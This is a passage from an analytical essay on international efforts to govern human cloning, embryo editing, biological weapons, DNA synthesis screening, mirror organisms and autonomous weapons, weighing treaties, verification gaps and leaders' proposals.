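The Assembly's legal committee, on which every member state sits, had already put off a decision in 2002. It had both proposals before it when it met on 6 November 2003. Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to adjourn the debate for two years, saying that the Islamic countries were not taking sides and that more time might bring a consensus.

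The rules allowed two speakers for the motion and two against. Belgium spoke in favour of shelving its own proposal, arguing that a vote on either text would be divisive. Uganda, which belonged to the Islamic group but had co-sponsored the total ban, said the matter could not wait. Spain objected that Iran had presented a substantive decision as a procedural one. According to the United Nations account, Nigeria's delegate asked afterwards why two years should work when one year had not, and whether the committee would ask for four years next.

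The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. A tie would have defeated it. Despite what Iran said about not taking sides, the roll call shows that delegates understood the motion's purpose. All 14 sponsors of the narrow ban voted to postpone, and none of the 45 sponsors of the total ban did. The states that wanted to ban only reproductive cloning stopped work on a treaty because they feared it would ban all human cloning.

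The United States and Costa Rica tried to reverse this in the full Assembly in December. They settled for cutting the delay to one year, apparently because they lacked the votes for more, as Aschwanden reported in *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two*. Britain said it was "profoundly disappointed" by the attempt. It also said it would never join a convention that banned therapeutic cloning worldwide, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*.

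Support for the total ban then weakened. By October 2004 several southern African countries had stopped backing it in the hope that research cloning might help against HIV, according to a supporter of stem-cell research cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *UN delay*. Spain later changed sides, after a new government took office in spring 2004. With neither group sure of winning, the committee agreed in November to give up on a treaty and write a declaration instead, based on an Italian text.

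Governments disagreed even about the declaration, which calls on states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which would leave each government to decide. South Africa said the wording was deliberately ambiguous and abstained. Britain thought the words "human life" could be read as a call for a total ban and voted against the declaration.

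On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. Of the two countries that had started the process, Germany voted in favour and France against. Norway had banned both kinds of cloning but still voted against the declaration because it lacked general support. According to the United Nations report of the debate, the British delegate called it "a weak, non-binding political statement", and Singapore's said the original initiative had been hijacked. Several governments that voted against it, including South Korea's and India's, said their policy on research cloning would not change.

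### Why agreement on the main point was not enough

No single state had a veto in these talks, since the committee decided by majority. The talks ended without a treaty because of how the two camps ranked the possible results. Britain wanted a narrow ban but preferred no treaty to a total ban. The United States wanted a total ban, and The Scientist's *UN delays cloning vote* reports that its adviser Susan Moore told the committee in October 2004 that a partial one was "unacceptable". If we take both at their word, each preferred no treaty to the one the other wanted.

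The American refusal is harder to defend than the British one. A total ban would have forced Britain to stop research it allowed, while a narrow ban would only have required the United States to outlaw a practice it already condemned. Research cloning was going to continue in Britain with or without a treaty, so the American refusal saved no embryos. The best defense of it is that a treaty against only one kind of cloning would have made the other look respectable and used up the political will for a wider ban. That could have happened, though the wider ban wasn't close to binding the countries that did the research.

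The supporters of the narrow ban also gave up rather easily. They could have written a treaty outside the UN and left it open for others to join. With Britain, China, Japan, France and Germany in it, such a treaty would have covered many of the laboratories that might have tried to clone a person.

Research cloning became much less important after 2006 and 2007, when a Japanese team led by Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells, and then human skin cells, into cells very like embryonic stem cells without making an embryo. Many laboratories switched to this method. Delegates could not have foreseen it in 2003, but Belgium had said that further scientific work would help clarify the debate. A treaty that banned reproductive cloning immediately and set a date for reviewing other forms of cloning might have suited the delegates better than either proposal.

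### What does bind

Leaders had more success in a smaller organisation, the Council of Europe, a human rights body that is separate from the EU and has 46 members today. It was already finishing a general treaty on medicine and human rights, the Oviedo Convention, when Dolly became famous, and it opened the treaty for signature in April 1997. That October, in the Council of Europe's *Action Plan* (1997), its heads of state and government promised to prohibit cloning aimed at creating genetically identical people and told their ministers to write a protocol "as soon as possible". The protocol was ready three months later.

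Article 13 of the convention allows interventions to change human genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of any descendants. Because the rule concerns the aim, a cancer treatment that happens to damage a patient's sperm cells does not break it, but heritable genome editing does, even to cure a fatal disease. Article 18 forbids the creation of human embryos for research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998* also excerpts the protocol's ban on any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another.

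The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) gives the position on 14 November 2025:

| | Oviedo Convention | Cloning protocol |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 December 1999 | 1 March 2001 |
| Ratifications | 31 | 24 |
| Signed but not ratified | Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, Ukraine | Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, San Marino, Sweden, Ukraine |
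| Not signed | Britain, Germany, Russia, the United States, Canada, Japan and others | The same states and others |

France signed the protocol on the day it opened in 1998 but has never ratified it, although Chirac had asked for a worldwide ban before anyone else at the Denver summit. French law forbids cloning, so the failure to ratify has little effect there, but it weakens France's request that other countries bind themselves. Russia has signed neither the protocol nor the convention, although its president has warned about engineered soldiers, which Article 13 of the convention would forbid.

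Britain and Germany stayed out of the convention. The British government found it too strict about embryo research, while German critics found it too lax, mainly because it allows some research on people who cannot consent. The UN had the same difficulty, but in the Council of Europe the countries that agreed went ahead without the others.

The protocol also avoided the question of when a human being begins. When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it took "human being" to mean only a person who has been born, which leaves research cloning outside the ban. Delegates in New York spent four years on that disagreement. The Dutch declaration dealt with it in one sentence, but as a result the treaty can mean different things in different countries.

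Neither text provides for inspectors. Each party has to set penalties in its own law, and the Council's secretary general can ask a government to explain how it is applying the convention. Some states outside the convention, including Germany, are bound by EU rules. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits reproductive cloning, and EU law forbids clinical trials of gene therapies that would alter a patient's germ line, the cells that pass genes to children.

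A non-binding declaration from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, reached far more countries. UNESCO's members adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights without opposition in November 1997, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it a year later. Article 11 states that practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings", shall not be permitted. On heritable changes, the declaration only calls for a committee to study practices that "could be" contrary to human dignity. Practically every government had therefore condemned reproductive cloning within nine months of the news about Dolly. Governments agreed quickly because no parliament had to ratify the text and no government had to change its law. The declaration also didn't settle whether cloning embryos for research was contrary to human dignity, and UN negotiators had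 to start again on that question four years later.

### The children born in China

Most of these negotiations concerned cloning, but scientists achieved heritable genome editing first, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born the next year.

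The experiment was hard to justify even for someone who supports embryo editing. The girls had no disease to cure, and clinics can already wash the sperm of a father with HIV to prevent him from infecting his child. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, so nobody could be sure they would protect the girls.

A Shenzhen court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison and a large fine in December 2019, and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. It convicted them of practising medicine illegally, because China had official guidelines against implanting edited embryos but no specific criminal offence. An amendment to China's criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

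Isasi (2002), written with the American lawyers George Annas and Lori Andrews, proposed a convention that would forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an embryo that was cloned or had intentionally modified genes. This was a clever limit, because it left laboratory research to each country. If adopted then, the convention would have banned the Shenzhen experiment sixteen years in advance. It might not have stopped the scientist, who ignored his own country's guidelines, but Chinese prosecutors would have had a clearer law, and he would have known that.

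### Boris Johnson's list of dangers

In his *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (2019), delivered that September, British prime minister Boris Johnson said that AI might mean helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators", and that synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, might regrow people's livers or bring "terrifying limbless chickens to our tables". He wanted governments to agree on "a common set of global principles" for new technologies and invited them to a summit in London the following year, but the Covid-19 pandemic began before it could take place.

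Johnson did not mention the edited children, which is strange in a speech about new technology ten months after the news. He was mainly worried about surveillance and censorship, and he wanted engineers to design technology for "freedom, openness and pluralism". Those principles offer some guidance on street cameras but almost none on embryos, because the parents who want to edit an embryo and the people who want to stop them can both appeal to freedom. He also called himself profoundly optimistic about technology and attacked "anti-scientific pessimism", so his principles would have been little help to a country that wanted a ban.

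He did notice that committees and company boards were already making the important decisions "month by month". He proposed that governments speak up in the bodies that write technical standards. That was practical for AI but is less useful for embryo editing, where the main dispute is whether to do it at all.

### From shock to guidelines

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee after the Shenzhen announcement. Early on, the committee said it would be irresponsible for anyone to go ahead with heritable editing in patients. In July 2021 it published a governance framework for all human genome editing, including treatments that make no heritable changes. The framework describes who could oversee each kind of work and applies this to hypothetical cases, such as a clinic that offers unproven editing to foreigners. The committee also recommended an international registry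 of research and a way for people to report suspected illegal experiments.

Governments do not ratify the framework, and it bans nothing. A scientist planning a secret experiment will not enter it in a registry. The reporting channel is more promising, because several people outside China had known or suspected what the experiment in Shenzhen involved and had nobody obvious to tell.

Scientists have proposed going further. In March 2019 eighteen researchers and ethicists from seven countries, including two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium. Countries would voluntarily pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others and had wide support at home. In May 2025 three international organisations that represent gene therapy researchers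 and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. Their members have a commercial reason to ask, though this does not make the request a bad one, because another scandal over edited babies could damage the market for treatments that already work. No group of national leaders has turned either proposal into an agreement.

For now, national laws are the main restriction on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 106 countries in 2020. They found 75 that prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly allowed them. The rest had no clear rule, so a clinic could try to offer the procedure in one of those countries. In the United States, the ban depends on a provision that Congress has attached to yearly spending laws since 2015, and it would lapse if Congress left the provision out one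 year. The provision stops the medicines regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

### Start-ups and the case for permission

Several American companies now hope that the law will change. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). The companies think editing could eventually cost as little as $5,000. Origin Genomics, in New York, is testing editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. It is also using other cells to test some tools that it designed with the help of AI. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a laboratory tank that holds up to 40 frozen embryos, donated by families with a history of serious genetic disease.

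Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, argues on behalf of such families that embryo editing should be allowed. She says that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases such as Huntington's, cystic fibrosis and Tay-Sachs. If doctors could correct the mutation in an embryo, the child would not get the disease or pass it on. A parent who has watched relatives die of Huntington's may think it cruel to ban such editing to protect the human genome in the abstract.

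Most of these parents have another option. A fertility clinic can test several embryos and implant one that does not carry the disease. If one parent has the usual single copy of the Huntington's mutation, each embryo has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. With five embryos, the chance that all of them carry it is about 3 per cent. If both parents are healthy carriers of cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 25 per cent chance of the disease, and the chance that all five have it is about 0.1 per cent. Testing is less useful to a woman who produces only two embryos, since there is a 25 per cent chance that both will carry the Huntington's mutation. It cannot help when both parents have cystic fibrosis, because essentially all of their embryos will have it too.

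The medical need for editing is therefore real but much smaller than Tie's hundreds of millions. Some religious opponents might also see an advantage in editing, because it could repair embryos that a clinic would otherwise throw away. But scientists have to destroy many embryos to develop the method, and Bush objected to research cloning for the same reason.

The case for a ban is strongest on safety. An editing tool can cut the DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells, and a test on a few cells may miss this. The child cannot consent, may not show the damage for decades and can pass it on to their own children. Doctors cannot undo an edit in every cell the way they can stop a drug. Laboratory work can reduce these risks, but the first children born with a particular edit will still face some of them.

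Opponents also doubt that editing would stop at disease, and they have some evidence. About 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss the future of human reproduction, and some were openly interested in making people smarter and stronger, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. If only rich parents could pay for such changes, their children could inherit a biological advantage as well as wealth. Supporters can reply that a law could allow edits only for a short list of fatal diseases. Such a list would be workable at first, but companies and parents would push to lengthen it. Resistance to HIV, the aim in Shenzhen, already falls somewhere between treatment and enhancement.

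Carefully permitting heritable editing makes sense in principle for couples who cannot have a healthy embryo in any other way, but not yet in practice, because nobody has shown that it is safe enough. A moratorium with an end date fits that position better than Article 13, which would prohibit heritable editing even if it became perfectly safe, until the parties amended it.

Permission would also require someone to monitor the edited children, and ideally their children, for many decades, which is a lot to expect of a start-up. Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders.

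## Engineered pathogens: a treaty without inspectors

The UN cloning talks failed because governments could not agree on what to forbid. They settled that question for biological weapons in 1972 with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the whole category. The convention binds 189 countries, but no independent body inspects them, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

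### A ban on purposes

On 25 November 1969 US president Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He said the United States would never use them, would limit its research to defence, and would dispose of its stocks. He warned that their consequences were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and that they could cause global epidemics. The United States lost little by the decision, since it kept its nuclear weapons, and an American germ arsenal might have encouraged poorer countries to build cheap ones. The decision is still a rare case of a great power taking the kind of voluntary first step that McNamara suggests for AI.

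The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

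The ban depends on purpose because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory may grow the same bacterium in the same tank. A list of forbidden materials would have outlawed much of medicine. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of daily reports on the treaty's meetings, explains that it also covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published work by researchers who used generative AI to design complete viral genomes, 16 of which functioned, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Those viruses infect only bacteria, but if someone designed a virus as a weapon, the 1972 text would already forbid it. This breadth is a great advantage, but the rule would require an inspector to judge what people intend.

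The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because the Soviet Union refused to allow foreign inspections on its territory, and the American and British governments accepted a treaty without them because they thought biological weapons had little military value. A country that suspects a breach can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained to the Council in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The accusation was part of a long disinformation campaign, but there was no neutral inspectorate that could clear the two countries.

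### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet government helped write the convention and was one of its three depositaries, but it then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From the mid-1970s, much of the work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used genetic engineering to make diseases harder to treat.

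In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but did not learn its scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who was by then Russia's president and had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it.

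The Soviet programme is the main evidence of what an unverified ban allows, and it is damning. It is harder to say whether inspectors would have stopped it. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up and denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines and left convinced that the work was offensive. They also knew where to look from Pasechnik's account, an advantage that ordinary inspectors would lack.

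Russia agreed in 1992 to further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories. According to The Washington Times (2025), an American government report described a multimillion-dollar renovation at one of them, in Sergiyev Posad, north of Moscow. The report also accused North Korea of having an offensive programme that includes genetically engineered agents. These are accusations by a rival, and no neutral body has the authority to check them.

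The convention has still had some use. Biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty much of the credit. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, offers another reason: the weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because the disease may spread back to the attacker. Both explanations are probably right, since a ban is easier to keep when few governments want to break it. Rules on AI would be harder to keep, because governments want frontier models very badly.

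### The protocol that Washington refused

In 1995, members of the convention began negotiating a binding protocol that would add inspectors, and by spring 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors from a new organisation would have visited some of these at random, and any member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected breach.

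On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that his government would not support the draft and that rewording it would not help. He argued that the protocol would not catch violators, who could hide illegal work within legal work or at undeclared sites. He also argued that visits could expose the trade secrets of biotechnology companies and show enemies what attacks the United States was preparing to defend against and where its defences were weak. The talks required consensus, and the other governments did not continue without the United States. In December the American delegation tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and that year's review conference broke up without a result.

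The United States objected that inspections would be too weak to find a weapon but could still expose a company's secrets. Both can be true, because inspectors would see an honest company's real work but only what a cheat chose to show them.

Supporters of the protocol had good answers, at least on trade secrets. The draft let the host limit what visitors saw, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and inspectors were already visiting American chemical plants under that treaty without ruining them. On detection, supporters replied that visits could be useful even if inspectors found no weapon. A cheating government would have to forge records, coach its staff and keep illegal work away from its best factories, which would make its programme smaller and more likely to leak. Supporters also complained that American negotiators, who now called the visits too weak, had spent years weakening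 them.

Visits could have exposed real defence secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials called the project defensive and therefore legal, and under the purpose rule they may have been right. But if Russia had built the same factory, Washington would almost certainly have called it a violation. The case helps explain why the Americans disliked visits and other countries wanted them.

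The protocol might not have detected a small, careful programme. But the United States did not offer a stronger system in its place, and the convention went another 25 years without inspections.

### Five working days left

*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes the discussion of verification since 2001 as largely stagnant. It restarted in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. By February 2026, members had formally or informally agreed on about 75 per cent of the group's draft report. By late August they had agreed on 93.5 per cent, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). The last session opens on 7 December 2026 and runs for five days.

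The percentages overstate the group's progress, because it works by consensus and every agreed paragraph is provisional until all members accept the whole report. The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, said in February that what remained might be the hardest part. Most governments broadly support the package, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Russia also blocked the agenda of the convention's annual meeting in December 2025, so the meeting lasted only a day.

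In several of the disputes, governments disagree about access and restraint, as they do over AI. The United States wants any verification to cover only the core prohibitions, while other delegations want it to cover all the treaty's provisions, including its promise of peaceful scientific cooperation. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to export equipment to them, but the exporters insist on deciding for themselves.

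Even complete success in December would create only a mechanism for scientific advice, another for cooperation and assistance, and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification after the 2027 review conference, with no inspectors. This is very little for four years' work, but failure would be worse. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates are already wondering whether to move part of the work to the 1925 protocol.

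### Tokayev's agency

In September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan asked the UN General Assembly for an International Agency for Biological Safety. It would build on the 1972 convention and answer to the Security Council. Kazakhstan has direct experience with biological weapons facilities, having inherited a huge Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, which it dismantled with American help.

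Tokayev's speech gave few details. Kazakhstan's *Concept note on the creation of an International Agency for Biological Safety* (2021) listed 16 functions for the agency. It would assess which biotechnologies have military uses, collect compulsory yearly reports, keep a register of discoveries that could help make weapons, coordinate emergency aid and support vaccine projects. It would have inspection powers modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members would fund it on the same scale as their UN dues. It would have a "small compact staff", partly working remotely, which would be too few people to do all this for the world's biotechnology.

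Accountability to the Security Council was a worse flaw, because Russia, the successor to the Soviet Union, which broke the convention most seriously, has a veto there. A resolution mentioning the agency came before the General Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2024. *Biological weapons*, from the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders's blog The Trench, reports that the United States said it wanted a self-governing organisation, Singapore wanted one that could investigate violations without outside interference, and the EU thought it too early to endorse a particular model. The committee adopted the resolution without a vote, but the text only encouraged the working group to consider the "possibility" of such an agency.

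Later that month, Kazakhstan's *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024) addressed much of the criticism. The new name replaced "safety", which usually refers to accidents, with "security". A country under attack could get emergency help through the agency before the Security Council made any decision. States would first create the agency and agree in principle that it would verify compliance, leaving the hardest question, how it would do so, to later negotiations. The paper cites the IAEA as a precedent, since it existed for 11 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it responsible for inspecting that treaty's members.

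This order is sensible because an agency is easier to strengthen once it has staff and a budget. But governments have not yet created the agency, and if they do, they may never give it the power to inspect. The Trench also warns that Kazakhstan's 24-article draft statute may be too detailed for talks that are working on separate pieces and may continue beyond 2032. Kazakhstan's foreign minister raised the idea at the UN in September 2026, according to Qazinform's *Tileuberdi presents Kazakhstan’s security, environmental and water Initiatives at UNGA General Debate*, and again in November, according to the Russian news agency Prime. Tokayev also signed Stubb and Støre's call, which makes him one of the few leaders to have backed international institutions for both AI and biology.

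Inspectors from such an agency could examine buildings and equipment, read production records, take samples and interview staff. They could not rely on the basic method of nuclear inspectors, who measure how much uranium or plutonium a country has and look for losses, because a laboratory could regrow its stock of microbes from a single hidden vial. The 2021 note acknowledges that compliance depends partly on intended use, so inspectors would look for mismatches, such as a supposed vaccine plant far larger than its sales could explain. This might well expose a program on the scale of Biopreparat, but probably not one run by a dozen people in a single laboratory.

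### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 Donald Trump, who rejects international control of AI, told the General Assembly that his administration would lead the effort to enforce this treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", although the United States had rejected the protocol. He did not say what the system would examine, who would run it, or what would happen if it found something, and the White House published no plan.

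Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised diplomats to treat it as a political opening and find the United States a role it would like, such as supplying AI tools that help poorer countries write their reports. That was good advice, but the United States gave them little to work with. The flyer for its lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno named several uses for AI, including flagging worrying research and improving checks on DNA orders. He did not mention verification until his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

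The American delegation submitted no working paper on the idea to that month's negotiations, and in August 2026 it questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft's passages on verification. The White House has also lost most of the people who might have developed a plan. It had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's term. By August 2026 it was relying on a handful of people, including a junior fellow without access to classified information, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which cites a *Washington Post* article.

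Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that an AI system could still help by comparing governments' yearly reports with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchases in many languages. It might detect, for example, that a busy laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing. This requires no visits, so it avoids some of the objections of 2001. But the reports are voluntary. Of 189 members, only 113 submitted one in the year the review examined, and 74 of those restricted access, leaving 39 public reports. A system that relied on public data would therefore provide far more information about open countries than about North Korea.

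False alarms would be another problem. Suppose the world has 20,000 relevant laboratories, five of which are making weapons, and the system flags 90 per cent of the guilty ones and 1 per cent of the innocent. It would flag about 200 innocent laboratories and four or five guilty ones, so about 98 per cent of accusations based on a flag alone would be wrong. The flags would help inspectors decide which laboratories to visit, but the convention has no inspectors.

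Acting on remote evidence alone is risky. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, partly because of a soil sample, and never produced convincing proof that the factory made weapons. Lewis cites the case as a warning, but he wrongly says the Americans suspected biological weapons rather than chemical ones. The Georgetown review sensibly proposes a voluntary one-year trial in which people check every flag and the country concerned can reply. Someone would still have to run the system, and Russia is unlikely to accept findings from an American one.

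### Checking DNA orders

Other proposals try to stop weapon makers when they need a supplier. Many biologists order custom DNA from manufacturers. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, calls this the moment when "digital ideas become physical reality" and wants governments to make screening of these orders compulsory.

DNA suppliers that screen orders compare each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, heads a company that does this. Many suppliers follow a common protocol through an industry group, but a firm that skips the checks saves money and may win the order. Companies rarely ask for regulation, as these suppliers do, and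 they have an obvious interest in making their competitors bear the same cost. Their argument is still sound, because a dangerous customer can get the DNA if even one supplier fails to check.

Screening of orders for synthetic nucleic acids is still mostly voluntary. A 2026 post on the blog The Counterfactual says that no country has a law requiring suppliers to do it. The United States instead made it a condition of research funding. Under a framework that followed Biden's 2023 order on AI, federally funded scientists were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that they missed the deadline. More than a year later, researchers working for Congress could not establish whether the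 revision was finished, according to Legis1 (2026).

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy covers federally funded science but not private buyers. The technical standard was also due to change on 13 October 2026, to require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a list. This matters because AI can help design such sequences. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that eleven days before the change, the government had still not issued the guidance it promised.

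A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would close the gap by having the commerce secretary require all suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A California bill has a similar aim. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread without diplomacy if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell in the United States. That could work quickly for companies that want American customers, but it would not affect suppliers that don't, or laboratories that make DNA on their own machines.

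Biden and Trump both took up screening at home, and DiNanno mentioned it in Geneva, but no national leader appears to have asked for an international agreement on it. Leaders may not need a new treaty, because the 1972 convention already obliges its members to prevent biological weapons on their own territory, and a screening law would be a reasonable way to do so. However, screening is aimed at terrorists and reckless individuals, and would not stop a government with a secret programme from making its own DNA.

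### Mirror organisms

In a December 2024 article in *Science*, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create "mirror" bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. An organism built entirely from the reversed forms might escape the defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise molecules largely by their shape. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards making a mirror organism, said that nobody should build one or fund the attempt without strong evidence that it would be safe.

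The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention restricts organisms by purpose, so it would forbid a mirror bacterium made as a weapon but not one made for peaceful research. Because the main fear is an accident, a useful ban would have to cover the organism whatever its maker intended. Such a ban should be easier to write than most rules in this field because the organism doesn't exist, no industry depends on it, and scientists could define it fairly precisely.

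Some researchers reply that the danger is speculative and that such an organism is at least a decade away. They also worry that a broad ban would cover mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and can be used to make longer-lasting drugs. The signers wanted work on these molecules to continue, so a ban could begin at the self-replicating cell. Scientists would still disagree about which earlier steps come too close to creating one.

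Restraint on mirror life is voluntary for now. No national leader is known to have proposed a treaty on it, although several have warned about engineered soldiers or limbless chickens. If leaders wait until they feel threatened, as Putin expects them to, somebody may already have made a mirror organism. If they acted now, no country would have to give up anything it already has.

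## Autonomous weapons: the AI treaty that states have discussed longest

Governments have had much longer to act on autonomous weapons than on mirror organisms or frontier AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, whom Goldberg interviewed in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, traces the debate to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the issue that year, and their experts first met in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. It dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, which had to decide in November 2026 whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

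### Appeals from Kyiv and the Vatican

In September 2025, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that the world was in its most destructive arms race ever because this one included AI. He asked for global rules on AI in weapons and called them as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. His own army relies on the technology. Many drones in the war have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If a person has already picked the target, such a drone probably isn't an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but a software change could let it pick targets itself.

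Zelensky was asking for limits on something Ukraine needs, which makes his appeal more credible than one from a country with nothing to give up. LB.ua reports that his government was among those that supported a new protocol in Geneva or were willing to accept one. But Ukraine could hardly keep to limits that Russia ignored.

Pope Leo XIV addressed autonomous weapons repeatedly in 2026. In his first encyclical, a major teaching letter, he wrote that nobody may hand the choice to kill to "opaque or automated processes", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Pope Francis had said much the same in 2024. On 30 October Leo asked UN members to take "concrete steps" towards a ban at their conference in Geneva, as UNN's *Machines are tools* recounts. The Holy See then sent the conference a paper, dated 19 November, that called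 for a binding agreement and, until there was one, a moratorium on developing the weapons, according to Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*.

The paper explains that human control requires whoever approves an attack to have a real opportunity to question the machine's recommendation and refuse it. If the pace of operations makes that impossible, the supervision is only nominal, according to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*. This standard is hard to meet. With the help of AI targeting systems, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. If a single officer had to approve all of them, the approval would be a formality, while fifty officers sharing the work around the clock would have over an hour for each target. A rule that a person must approve every strike therefore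 does little to ensure human control unless it also covers how much time that person has.

### Ban some weapons, restrict the rest

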